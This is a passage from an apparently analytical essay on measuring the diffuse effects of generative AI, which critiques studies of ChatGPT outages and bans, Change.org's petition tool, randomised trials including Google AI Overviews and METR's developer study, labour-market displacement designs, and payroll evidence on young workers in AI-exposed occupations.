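The first estimate was probably too large. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, and a fall of half would mean that Italian programmers already depended on it for a large share of their work. The estimate also covers only two working days, so a single local event could have moved the average. The reversal for less experienced users is harder to explain, and is a reason not to rely heavily on either result alone. Anyone who got round the block was still using ChatGPT, so both estimates measure the effect of making access inconvenient.

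Service outages are shorter but happen more often, which lets researchers average over many of them. The accounting researchers Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that share trading fell while ChatGPT was down, particularly in companies that had just released news. This is fairly convincing evidence that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret news. Outages are not entirely random, though, because services can fail when too many people use them at once. If trading was also heavy at those times, the comparison would understate the drop.

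### An AI writing tool that reached Australia late

Staged launches instead give some people a tool before others. In 2023 Change.org, a site where people publish petitions for others to sign, added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. American, British and Canadian users had full access from 2 October, and Australians got it eleven weeks later. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) compared petitions from those countries before and after the launch, leaving out 26 weeks when the company was testing the tool on some users. They estimate that the tool wrote more than half of the petitions published by people who had access.

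| Outcome | Before the tool | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words |
| Median reading level | US grade 8 | +1.5 grades |
| Average similarity between petitions (scale −1 to 1) | 0.24 | +0.056 |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | About 35% | −2.5 points (interval −6.4 to +1.3) |

The petitions became longer, more complex and more alike, but they were no more successful, and the share reaching ten signatures did not improve. The interval for comments rules out a gain of more than 1.3 points, which is good evidence that the tool did not help much. The study is much less informative about harm. Its standard error is about 1.8 points, so by the 2.8 rule it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a change only if the change was at least 5 points, about a seventh of the usual success rate.

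Independent raters judged the petitions written with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive, so their lack of success is puzzling. One possible explanation is that petitions compete for a limited number of signers. If every petition becomes 10 percent more persuasive and people still sign as many as before, no petition gains. An experiment that gave the tool to a random half of American users might have found that they gained signatures, but only by drawing them away from the other half. Because the company launched the tool to whole countries, the study comes closer to measuring the aggregate effect, which is what matters for a diffuse harm.

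Because Australia is the main comparison, events specific to Australia that autumn could distort the estimates. Australians voted in a national referendum on 14 October, less than two weeks into the period. Corpus and colleagues got similar results with a comparison group that also included New Zealand and India, although New Zealand held a general election on the same day. A referendum cannot plausibly explain why petitions elsewhere became about 50% longer. But it could shift the share of petitions that attract a comment by one or two percentage points, and the estimated effect on that share is only 2.5 percentage points.

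People in all these countries could already use ChatGPT, so the study measures the effect of a website offering an AI tool to people who had access to one elsewhere. The comparison ended in December 2023, when Australia got the tool.

### Harms that build up slowly

A short difference in access can reveal only effects that appear quickly. Suppose each month of chatbot use reduces visits to reference websites by 1 percent, by gradually changing habits. An eleven-week head start would create a gap of about 2.5 percent between the early and late countries, which a study with a standard error of two points would probably miss. After three years of use, visits would be down by 30 percent in both countries, but the gap would still be about 2.5 percent, because the late country started losing visits at the same rate as soon as it got access.

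Taking a technology away does not always undo its effects. When the television network NBC withdrew its programmes from iTunes, piracy of them rose by 11 percent relative to other networks' programmes. When NBC returned nine months later, piracy fell by much less than it had risen. In their review, Danaher and colleagues attribute this to the one-time effort of learning to pirate, which viewers had already made. A study of an AI ban would have the same problem, because it would measure how people behave after they have learned to use AI, not how they would have behaved if they had never learned.

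The difference can even make a harm look like a benefit. A programmer might write 100 lines of code a day before chatbots and 120 with one, but only 80 without it after two years of relying on it. A sudden ban would then cut her output from 120 to 80, and a researcher comparing her with programmers elsewhere would conclude that the chatbot adds 40 lines a day. It adds only 20, and the researcher would be counting the other 20, which she can no longer write because she has lost skill, as a benefit of the chatbot.

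Effects on supply take even longer to appear. If piracy discouraged studios from making films, 18 weeks of sales data would not show it, since a film takes years to produce. Danaher and colleagues note in their review that researchers do not know what delay to expect. The economist Joel Waldfogel tried to measure the effect on music by counting how many albums from each year later appeared on critics' lists of the best ever. He found no drop after Napster, but recording had also become much cheaper, so he could not tell whether there would have been more good albums without file sharing. If chatbots reduce the reward for writing reference articles or answering strangers' questions online, the loss could be just as slow to appear, and cheaper writing tools could hide it in the same way.

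Sudden changes in access allow a clean comparison, but they tend to end within weeks, when a company restores the service, users find a way around the block or the last country gets the tool. Some governments have kept foreign chatbots out for years, but their countries also differ from those that allow them in laws, media and domestic AI services, so outcomes would probably have diverged anyway.

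## Randomised experiments and their spillovers

In a randomised experiment, researchers decide by lottery who gets a technology, so enthusiasm, income and skill cannot affect which group a person is in. The groups still differ by chance, but the standard error shows how large such differences tend to be. Researchers also do not need to assume that the groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. However, estimates from small samples are still imprecise, and the technology can affect people who did not get it.

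### The Polish book trial

Hardy, Krawczyk and Tyrowicz ran the only large randomised trial in the piracy dispute. They invited 70 Polish publishers, and nine stayed to the end. The publishers supplied lists of recent and fairly popular books. The researchers grouped similar titles, mostly in pairs from the same publisher, and protected a random half of them. If the publishers had chosen which books to protect, they would probably have picked the likely bestsellers, because they all believed that piracy hurt their sales.

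For a year an anti-piracy agency, Plagiat.pl, searched 53 websites for pirated books. It sent takedown notices for the protected titles, and new ones whenever a copy reappeared, but only counted copies of the other titles. The publishers did not know which books were protected, so they could not shift their advertising in response. The notices reduced the number of pirated copies of the protected titles online, and research assistants who searched for those copies found them less often and took longer.

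The final sample had 239 titles. Protected titles sold about 5 percent more on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hardy and colleagues calculated that they would have needed about 900 titles for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent effect.

Even 900 titles looks too low. Their simplest regression, on 228 titles, gives an effect of 0.109 on a logarithmic scale, or about 12 percent, with a standard error of 0.203. The 95 percent interval runs from a 25 percent loss to a 66 percent gain. By the 2.8 rule, detecting a 10 percent effect requires a standard error of about 0.034, a sixth of the regression's. That takes about 36 times as many titles, or roughly 8,000. Comparing titles only within matched pairs would lower that number, but reaching 900 would require removing almost nine tenths of the variation in sales.

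### How a prior became a finding

Hardy and colleagues then turned to Bayesian analysis, which combines new data with a prior, a probability distribution describing which effects are plausible before anyone looks at the data. The result is called the posterior. When the prior and the error in the new estimate are both bell-shaped, the posterior average is a weighted average of the prior's centre and the new estimate. Each is weighted by one divided by its variance, so the more precise source counts for more.

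The researchers took their prior from the study of blocked piracy websites in Britain, which had found a 7 to 12 percent rise in legal viewing. They centred it on 9.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.25 points so that 95 percent of it fell within that range. Weighting by inverse variance gives the prior a weight of 1/0.0125², or 6,400, and the Polish data a weight of 1/0.203², or about 24. The year-long trial therefore has 0.4 percent of the weight in the combined estimate. The researchers also tried wider priors.

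| Standard deviation of the prior | Approximate weight on the Polish data | Posterior interval for the gain in sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 points | 0.4% | 7.4% to 11.7% |
| 2.5 points | 1.5% | 5.6% to 13.5% |
| 5 points | 6% | lower end at about 1% |

All three intervals exclude zero, and the abstract reports a "significant sales boost of about 9 per cent". But with the narrowest prior, the posterior average would have fallen only from 9.5 to 9.4 percent if the trial had instead found protected books selling about 10 percent less than the others. That interval would have reached zero only if protected books had sold a few copies for every billion that the others sold. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge in the text that the prior largely drives the intervals, which is hard to reconcile with the wording of the abstract.

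The choice of prior is also doubtful. The range of 7 to 12 percent is a spread of estimates from one British study, and it leaves out both the uncertainty in each estimate and the possibility that Polish books differ from British film streaming. It also describes people who had used the blocked sites, about a quarter of the British panel. If a quarter of Polish book buyers responded in the same way and the rest did not respond, total sales would rise by about 2.4 percent.

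In a study closer in subject, the economist Imke Reimers found that takedown notices raised e-book sales by 10 to 20 percent but had no detectable effect on printed books. Hardy and colleagues did not use her results as a prior because the books she studied were older and sold more in electronic form. Those are fair reasons, but with a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the same Polish data would have given an estimated gain of 0.2 percent.

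In an earlier summary of the trial, Hardy and colleagues wrote that removing pirated copies "had no bearing on legal sales". That was also too strong, because it treated a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. The sales data support neither claim. A prior is a sensible way to keep a weak study from producing wild estimates, but readers need to see how far the data moved it, which here was about a hundredth of a percentage point.

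### Giving AI to people at random

Most randomised trials of AI measure how well people do a task. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant, and then a follow-up exercise that everyone did without AI. The assistant improved everyone's performance on the main task, and people with less education gained much more. Performance on the follow-up exercise still differed by education.

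Loss of skill is one of the diffuse harms people fear from AI, and detecting it requires testing people without the tool. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI, and then tested them without it. Those who had used AI scored higher immediately, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. But only access to AI was randomised, so if students chose how to use it, this last difference could reflect selection, because keener students may have preferred tutoring.

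Whether a tool looks harmful can also depend on which outcomes researchers measure. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with customer-service agents at Alibaba, an AI tool made the agents faster and raised their customer ratings. But customers contacted the company again just as often, which suggests that the agents were not solving more of the customers' problems. Quality also declined among the best agents. A trial that reported only average speed and ratings would have missed both findings.

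### Removing AI summaries from search results

Google now puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above many of its search results. Website owners fear that people read the summary without visiting the sites it draws on. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that users clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to results pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to those without one. The study makes no causal claim, and the kinds of question that trigger a summary may lead to fewer clicks anyway.

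Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested this by paying 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer to install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95 percent of both groups noticed no change or were unsure, so their expectations probably had little effect on the results.

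PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported the figures from the June 2026 revision. Summaries appeared in about 41 percent of searches. In those searches, people clicked through to outside websites 0.62 times on average when the extension hid the summary and 0.37 times when they saw it, about 40 percent less. In searches that triggered no summary, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. The extra visits were no shorter than the others, which counts against Google's claim that summaries leave websites with fewer but better visitors.

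Across all searches the loss is smaller. Users with ordinary Google made an average of 0.53 outside clicks per search. Hiding the summaries would add an average of 0.25 clicks to 41 percent of searches, which raises the overall average to about 0.63. The summaries therefore reduced these users' visits to websites from Google by about 16 percent.

The experiment also made it possible to check the simple comparison between pages with and without summaries, which could not have been done otherwise. In the April draft, participants whose extension hid the summaries made 0.61 clicks per search that would have triggered one and 0.66 per search that would not. The kind of question therefore mattered little, at least among these participants, and the raw gap in clicks between pages with and without summaries was close to the true effect.

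Participants were equally satisfied with their searches whether or not they saw the summaries. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries take visitors from publishers without measurably improving the user's experience. The experiment provides good evidence about two weeks of searching, but little about the long-run effects on the information ecosystem. Both groups searched the same web, and nearly all of the publishers' other readers saw the summaries. If some publishers close because they lose visitors, both groups will find fewer good pages, so comparing the groups will not reveal that loss.

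The experiment had a third group, whose searches the extension redirected to AI Mode, Google's chatbot version of search. Many of these people uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so those who remained were no longer a random group. They clicked through 0.36 times per search and were much less satisfied, but Agarwal and Sen treat the result as exploratory.

### What goes wrong during the trial

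Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers in the summer of 2025 about experiments that measure how much AI helps people perform a task. The researchers described 16 studies, which ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. If a study splits 110 people into two equal groups, the 2.8 rule gives a minimum detectable effect of about half a standard deviation. A study of that size can detect a big improvement on a task but is far too small to detect the slight losses that make up a diffuse harm.

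An AI tool can change during a trial. A researcher planning a cybersecurity study noticed that the model had begun to refuse many more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available. If a company updates its model for everyone at once, the random assignment remains valid, but the result applies to a mixture of versions. If participants use different versions at the same time, the treatment is no longer well defined.

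Another problem is that people in the control group use AI anyway. Patients in a drug trial can rarely get the drug elsewhere, but anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. Suppose AI raises scores by 10 points and a fifth of the control group secretly uses it. The gap between the groups is then 8 points, and it shrinks further as AI becomes part of ordinary software. Participants also share what they have learned, especially in classrooms and offices. The researchers suggested locked-down laptops, separate schedules for the two groups, and an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to cheating without losing their pay. These measures protect the comparison but make the setting less like ordinary life.

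People may also refuse to go without AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it repeated a trial from 2025. Fortune reported that the 16 experienced software developers in the original trial worked more slowly with AI than without it. According to a summary by Dubach, the 95 percent interval ran from 2 to 39 percent more time per task. The repeat covered 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI and new ones 4 percent less, but both intervals included zero.

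METR considers the new figures unreliable, and probably too low, because more developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants also said they had held back some tasks. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six. The true saving is two hours out of ten, or 20 percent. If she keeps those four tasks out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them by hand, the trial finds no saving. This is an early sign of entrenchment, since researchers can still assign AI use at random but fewer people will agree to take part.

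### When the control group loses

Even if nobody cheats, a trial can give misleading results when the treated and untreated groups compete. In the Polish trial, a reader who couldn't find a free copy of a protected novel might have bought that novel instead of an unprotected one.

The clearest evidence comes from the job market. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) studied a French programme in which private agencies gave intensive help finding work to young graduates who had been unemployed for six months or more. An ordinary trial would help a random half of them and compare the two halves. But if the graduates who got help took jobs that the others would have got, the trial would show a benefit even though total employment had not changed.

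Crépon and colleagues therefore held two lotteries. They sorted 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, the first lottery determined whether 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of eligible job seekers in each area would be offered help. The second lottery picked the individuals in each area. Job seekers in areas with no programme formed a comparison group that did not have to compete with anyone receiving help.

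After eight months, graduates who had been offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than graduates in the same areas who had not. But those not offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have one than graduates in areas without the programme. Graduates offered help were therefore only 0.3 points more likely to have a long-term job than those in areas without the programme, with a standard error of 1.1 points. By twelve months, the gap within areas had disappeared.

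The estimates imply that for every 1,000 people who took up the help, 36 found long-term work because of it. Among the about 2,300 eligible job seekers in the same areas who did not receive it, 48 lost out on a job as a result, which makes a net loss of 12 jobs. A conventional trial would have shown a gain of 57. Crépon and colleagues warn against taking the net loss literally, since zero is well within the margin of error.

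The evidence for displacement is weaker than it appears from these figures, because the 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10 percent level. The estimated losses grow with the share offered help, from 1.2 points in the 25 percent areas to 2.6 and then 3.9. This is what one would expect if people were competing for the same jobs, but the differences could easily be chance. The losses appeared mainly among men, which Crépon and colleagues could not explain. They were largest in the weakest job markets, at 7.7 points, which fits the theory that displacement is worst when jobs are scarce.

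The conclusion also changed over time, much as it did in the Polish trial. J-PAL (2011), a research network that specialises in randomised trials, summarised the experiment as showing no displacement. In slides from March 2012, Crépon and colleagues estimated that the programme had created about twice as many jobs as it had taken from other people. By December they reported more jobs lost than found. The March estimate covered only fixed-term contracts, while the December one covered all long-term jobs, so part of the change comes from the choice of outcome. The experiment is strong evidence that displacement can cancel a programme's benefits, but much weaker evidence of how often it does.

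### A two-level trial of AI and entry-level hiring

The same design could measure what AI does to jobs for new workers. Suppose a government offers free AI tools and training to firms.

1. Researchers divide the country into local job markets and sort them into groups of similar areas.
2. Within each group, a lottery sets the share of firms that will get the offer, for example none, half or all.
3. In the areas where half will get it, a second lottery picks the firms.
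4. A year later, the researchers count entry-level hires at every firm in every area, including those that got nothing.

The table gives invented results for areas with 100 firms each.

| Share of firms with the tool | Hires per firm with it | Hires per firm without it | Total hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | 1,000 |
| Half | 9 | 8 | 850 |
| All | 8 | – | 800 |

Within the half-and-half areas, firms with the tool hire one more person than firms without it, so a researcher running a conventional trial would conclude that AI raises entry-level hiring by 12.5 percent. But firms without the tool hire two fewer people than firms in untouched areas, perhaps because they have lost customers to rivals that have it. Total hiring is 15 percent lower in the half-and-half areas than in the untouched ones, so the conventional estimate has the wrong sign. Hiring is 20 percent lower in the areas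 where every firm has the tool, and researchers could not work out this effect of full adoption from the other two rows.

This design needs many areas because the effect on total hiring is estimated by comparing whole areas. Suppose hiring in similar areas typically differs by 15 percent for unrelated reasons. By the 2.8 rule, detecting a 15 percent fall would take about 16 areas for each share, while detecting a 5 percent fall would take about 141, or 423 areas in all for three shares. The French experiment had 235. *Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2018) also shows that designs which measure spillovers better have less power to detect the average effect of the treatment. According to a post on the World Bank's development blog, splitting people equally between treated, untreated neighbours and untouched areas is not automatically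 the best choice.

Many firms in the control areas would already be using AI. If 30 percent of firms use it there, and 80 percent use it in areas where every firm is offered free tools, the trial compares hiring at those two levels of adoption and cannot show how the first 30 percent affected hiring.

The areas also have to be separate markets. This was roughly true in France, where only 17 percent of the eligible young people who found work had to move for it. It might also be true for estate agents or care homes. But a translation agency can take clients from anywhere in the country, so its AI tools could reduce hiring in areas where no firm received the offer. The trial would then understate the total loss.

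## Comparing jobs more and less exposed to AI

Researchers who cannot run a trial of that kind can still compare occupations. A language model can do much of a bookkeeper's work but hardly any of a roofer's. If AI is reducing employment, bookkeeping jobs should decline relative to roofing jobs. To make this comparison across hundreds of occupations, researchers need a numerical measure of each one's exposure to AI.

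### Two ways to score a job

One way to measure an occupation's exposure to AI is to rate its tasks, which are listed in O*NET, a US government database. In a 2024 study that many others now rely on, Eloundou and colleagues had people and OpenAI's model GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do so alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's exposure is the average of its task scores. For example, a clerk with five equally important tasks, of which two score 1, two score 0.5 and one scores 0, has an exposure of 0.6.

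The other method uses logs of what people do with AI. The Anthropic Economic Index, published by the maker of the chatbot Claude, matches users' conversations to O*NET tasks and reports each occupation's share of them. It also separates "automative" conversations, in which people hand over a task outright or feed errors back until the result works, from "augmentative" ones, in which they revise drafts with the model, ask it to explain something or have it check their own work.

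The ratings measure what an early-2023 model could do in principle, without accounting for cost, regulation or whether any employer has tried it. The logs record actual use, but only by one company's customers. Job losses can also cause the AI use that the logs record. If an employer cuts junior analysts for some other reason and the remaining staff turn to Claude to cope, the logs will show heavy AI use in an occupation that was already shrinking. Later job losses cannot affect ratings made in 2023, which is a good reason to prefer the ratings for the main comparison. Finding out whether a particular firm uses AI requires data on adoption, which neither method provides.

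### From scores to an estimate

Difference-in-differences turns the scores into an estimate. In its simplest form, the regression for employment *E* in occupation *o* and month *t* is

ln(*E*ₒₜ) = αₒ + βₜ + δ(Exposedₒ × Afterₜ) + εₒₜ

αₒ captures anything permanent about an occupation, such as its size, and βₜ captures anything that changes all occupations by the same proportion in a given month, such as a recession. Exposedₒ is 1 for occupations with high scores, Afterₜ is 1 for months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and εₒₜ is the remainder. The coefficient δ is the extra change in exposed occupations. It measures the effect of AI only if exposed and less exposed occupations would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

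The table shows the calculation for American workers aged 22 to 25. Each group starts at 1,000 jobs, and the growth rates come from the payroll study described below.

| Jobs held by workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 1,000 | 890 | −11% |
| Less exposed occupations | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |
| More exposed occupations, had they kept pace | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |

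The two growth rates differ by 21 percentage points. If exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have had 1,100 jobs, so the shortfall is 210 jobs, or 19 percent of 1,100. In the regression, δ is ln(0.89) − ln(1.10), or about −0.21, which converts to the same 19 percent shortfall.

Researchers can add a third comparison, with older workers in the same occupations. If demand for bookkeeping fell for reasons unrelated to AI, 45-year-old bookkeepers should suffer too. This check is weaker than it looks, because employers who want fewer staff usually stop hiring before they start firing, so a slowdown from any cause will affect the youngest workers first.

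### What the payroll records show

The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for companies with over 26 million American employees. The main sample covers full-time workers at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026, about 3.5 to 5 million people a month. The study sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. The lowest group includes hand labourers, cleaners and plumbers, the middle one includes nurses and truck drivers, and the highest includes software developers.

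The study found no sign of economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The 19 percent shortfall appeared only among workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in those groups rose by about 10 percent.

In a regression across 608 occupations, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 17.9 percent relative to the least exposed fifth, with a standard error of 3.6 points. By the 2.8 rule, the smallest gap this design could reliably detect is about 10 percent, even with data on millions of workers. For workers over 50, the estimated gap is 0.9 percent with a standard error of 2.9 points, so their employment could have fallen by several percent without the study detecting it.

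The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Since 2022 young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. But the hiring rate for young people fell further in the most exposed occupations. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a graduate who had applied for more than 500 entry-level jobs since the previous December and thought AI might be part of the reason the search was so hard.

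Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether the kind of AI use matters. Among workers aged 22 to 25, a one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's use of AI to automate work was associated with about 10 percent lower employment. The association weakened steadily with age and almost vanished for workers over 50. Use of AI to augment work had no clear relationship with young people's employment and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. They call this age pattern their most direct evidence on mechanism. It is suggestive, but it depends on the Claude logs and on Claude's own classification of the conversations.

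Base salaries changed similarly over time at all levels of exposure to AI, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

### Why 16 percent and 19 percent are different measures

The November 2025 version of the study reported a decline of 16 percent, and the August 2026 revision reports 19 percent. The two figures measure different things, so comparing them does not show how much the gap grew. On the current measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and widened by about 4 points over the following year.

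The 16 percent came from a regression that compared jobs within the same firm. It gives each firm its own effect for each month, which removes anything that affects all of a firm's jobs equally. If a bank froze all hiring because its profits fell, the freeze would not count as an effect of AI. But the within-firm estimate has become less stable. The revision matches job titles to exposure scores better, fills in some missing occupations, and adds more months of data. The table shows the within-firm decline for workers aged 22 to 25 relative to the least exposed fifth, converted from logarithms.

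| Exposure group | August 2025 release | Same sample rules, data to June 2026 | Looser sample rules, data to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | 11% | 5% (not significant) | 7% |
| Second most exposed fifth | 10% | 12% | 11% |

Under the original rules, the decline for the most exposed fifth has halved and is now smaller than the second group's. If AI exposure caused the decline, we would expect the most exposed fifth to fall more, but the estimates are too imprecise for this to be strong evidence.

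The within-firm estimate can miss some of AI's effect, so it is not necessarily better than the 19 percent. If AI takes customers away from a translation agency and the whole agency shrinks, the firm's monthly effect absorbs the loss, and the regression attributes none of it to AI. A reasonable reading is that the gap between young people's more and less exposed jobs is between 5 and 19 percent, depending on whether firm-level changes should count.

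### A decline that started too early

A pre-trend is the most serious problem for the claim that AI caused the gap. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth, because knowledge workers were better protected from the pandemic's effects than cleaners and kitchen staff. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, and by June 2026 relative employment had fallen about another 17 points.

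Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped once levels were normal, whereas this decline continued for more than three years. This is a fair point, but the 13-point fall before ChatGPT appeared took about 29 months, or 0.45 points a month. At that pace, the next 43 months would have produced a further fall of 19 points, slightly more than the actual fall. On these rounded figures, the decline did not speed up when ChatGPT appeared. The event-study graph cannot show whether the recovery from the pandemic ended in late 2022 and AI then happened to continue the decline at a similar rate, or whether one slower change, unrelated to chatbots, ran through the whole period.

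*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found a similar pattern in US administrative data, which classify jobs by industry instead of occupation. Hiring of early-career workers in exposed industries dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, across most sectors. But a triple-difference analysis, which adds a third comparison of the kind described above, found some evidence that the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

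Even an immediate drop is suspicious, because firms need time to adopt a new tool and reorganise work around it. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, make this objection in *Looking for the Ladder*, noting that nearly half of the decline in the original payroll study had happened by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. Google sells AI, so its economists have an interest in the answer, but anyone can check the timing in the data.

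In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly conceded the point. With the within-firm controls, the decline became noticeable only in 2024, and they attributed the earlier part of the decline at least partly to other causes. The later start is more plausible for an effect of AI, but it relies on the within-firm results, which weakened in the August revision.

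### Testing the rival explanations

Each rival explanation is something else that happened to exposed jobs at about the same time. The usual test is to add a measure of it to the regression and see whether the gap shrinks. The table gives the results for workers aged 22 to 25 from the sample of firms observed since 2018.

| Added control | Most exposed fifth against least exposed (standard error) |
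|---|---|
| None | −17.9% (3.6) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8% (4.1) |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3% (4.0) |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2% (4.6) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1% (5.3) |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees together | −8.0% (5.7) |

Iscenko and Curto Millet consider rising interest rates the most plausible cause of the slump in young people's hiring, partly because the slump began before ChatGPT. The US Federal Reserve raised rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026).

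Controlling for interest rates hardly changes the estimate, but the control may miss some of their effect. Its measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020, covers workers of all ages and mostly reflects industries that make goods, such as construction. If software firms and consultancies reacted differently to the 2022 increases, the control would not capture it. A better argument against interest rates as the explanation is that the gap kept widening for almost three years after they peaked. Rates may well explain some of the fall in 2022 and 2023, but they are a poor explanation for what happened in 2025 and 2026.

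Beginners are harder to train over video calls, so firms whose staff work from home may prefer to hire experienced people. According to The Daily Upside, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work. Unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1 percent in 2017–2019 to 3.7 percent in 2022–2025, so remote work would account for about 0.4 percentage points of the increase.

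In the payroll data, controlling for remote work reduces the gap only slightly. The gap also exists among jobs that people cannot do from home, which include exposed occupations such as bank tellers and receptionists, so remote work cannot easily explain it there.

Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts, and found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring faded once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got the opposite result when they ran a nearly identical regression on the payroll data. With AI exposure and remote work both included, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with a 1.52-percentage-point fall in the junior share of new hires by 2025, relative to 2019, while remote work was associated with a small rise.

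The payroll result also depends on using 2019 as the base year. The AI coefficient for 2018 is −0.59, nearly as large as the one for 2022, which means that 2019 was an unusually good year for juniors in exposed jobs. With 2018 as the base year, the fall by 2025 is about 0.9 points.

**Earlier over-hiring.** Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back in 2022 and 2023, which Fortune listed in June 2026 among critics' explanations for the gap. Leaving out computer occupations barely changed the estimate, and leaving out technology firms lowered it slightly, so the gap is not confined to technology. This does not rule out over-hiring by banks, marketing agencies and call centres. But a correction for over-hiring should stop once staffing returns to normal, and the gap had passed its pre-pandemic level by the end of 2022.

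Controlling for degrees halves the gap, and in the sample of firms observed since 2021 the estimate falls to 6 percent and is no longer significant. Whether this is evidence against an AI effect depends on why education is related to the gap. Pupils and students lost learning during the pandemic, which may have made employers less keen on new graduates. In that case education is a confounder and the lower estimate is closer to the truth. But language models are good at the written, teachable knowledge that degrees provide. If employers hire fewer graduates because a chatbot can do what they learned, controlling for education removes part of the effect the study set out to measure.

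The effects of AI exposure and education are hard to separate because the two overlap so much. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has more than 35 percent graduates. Splitting the sample by education helps a little. In occupations where over 70 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell about as much in less exposed jobs as in more exposed ones. Where fewer than 30 percent have degrees, employment did clearly worse in more exposed jobs, even for workers up to the age of 30. AI exposure therefore predicts job losses better among clerks than among professionals, which fits poorly with the popular view that AI is mainly hurting graduates.

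A general hiring slump could also explain the gap. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" market in which people who already have jobs keep them and newcomers struggle. This might affect exposed occupations more because more of their workers start at 22 or later, after college. But the gap also appears among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that do not need a degree, where this reasoning does not apply.

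With all three controls included, the 95 percent interval runs from a 19 percent loss to a 3 percent gain, so I use the tests only to rank the rival explanations. Interest rates and over-hiring in technology look unlikely to explain most of the gap. Education remains a serious candidate, and the role of remote work is unsettled.

### How a 20-point gap can open with no jobs lost

Even if AI caused the whole 19 percent gap, that figure would not be the share of young people's jobs that AI destroyed. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in less exposed ones. AI leads employers to hire 10 fewer people for exposed jobs, and all 10 find less exposed work, perhaps in a shop or a care home. Exposed employment falls to 90 and less exposed employment rises to 110. The gap is 20 points, although total employment is still 200. This is a spillover, because the comparison group has absorbed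 the people who lost out.

In the payroll sample, 57 of every 100 young workers held jobs in the two most exposed groups in November 2022, and 43 held other jobs. By June 2026, the number in the most exposed groups had fallen to about 51 and the number in other jobs had risen to about 47. The total had fallen 2 percent, to 98. The loss due to AI depends on what the total would have been without AI.

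| Assumption about young workers' employment without AI | Jobs in June 2026 per 100 in 2022 | Loss due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs would have grown by 10%, like the others | 110 | 12 |
| All jobs would have grown by 6%, like the sample as a whole | 106 | 8 |
| There would have been no growth | 100 | 2 |
| The total would have fallen anyway, and AI only moved people between jobs | 98 | 0 |

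All four rows are consistent with a 19 percent gap. Difference-in-differences removes βₜ, the change common to all occupations. Part of the aggregate effect is in that term, as it was in the Megaupload study.

The same problem affects the reassuring finding that total employment grew. No comparison shows how much it would have grown without AI. The sample also favours firms that survived, and employment there rose by 6.3 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for all American payrolls. Spending on data centres may also have raised employment while AI was reducing it elsewhere.

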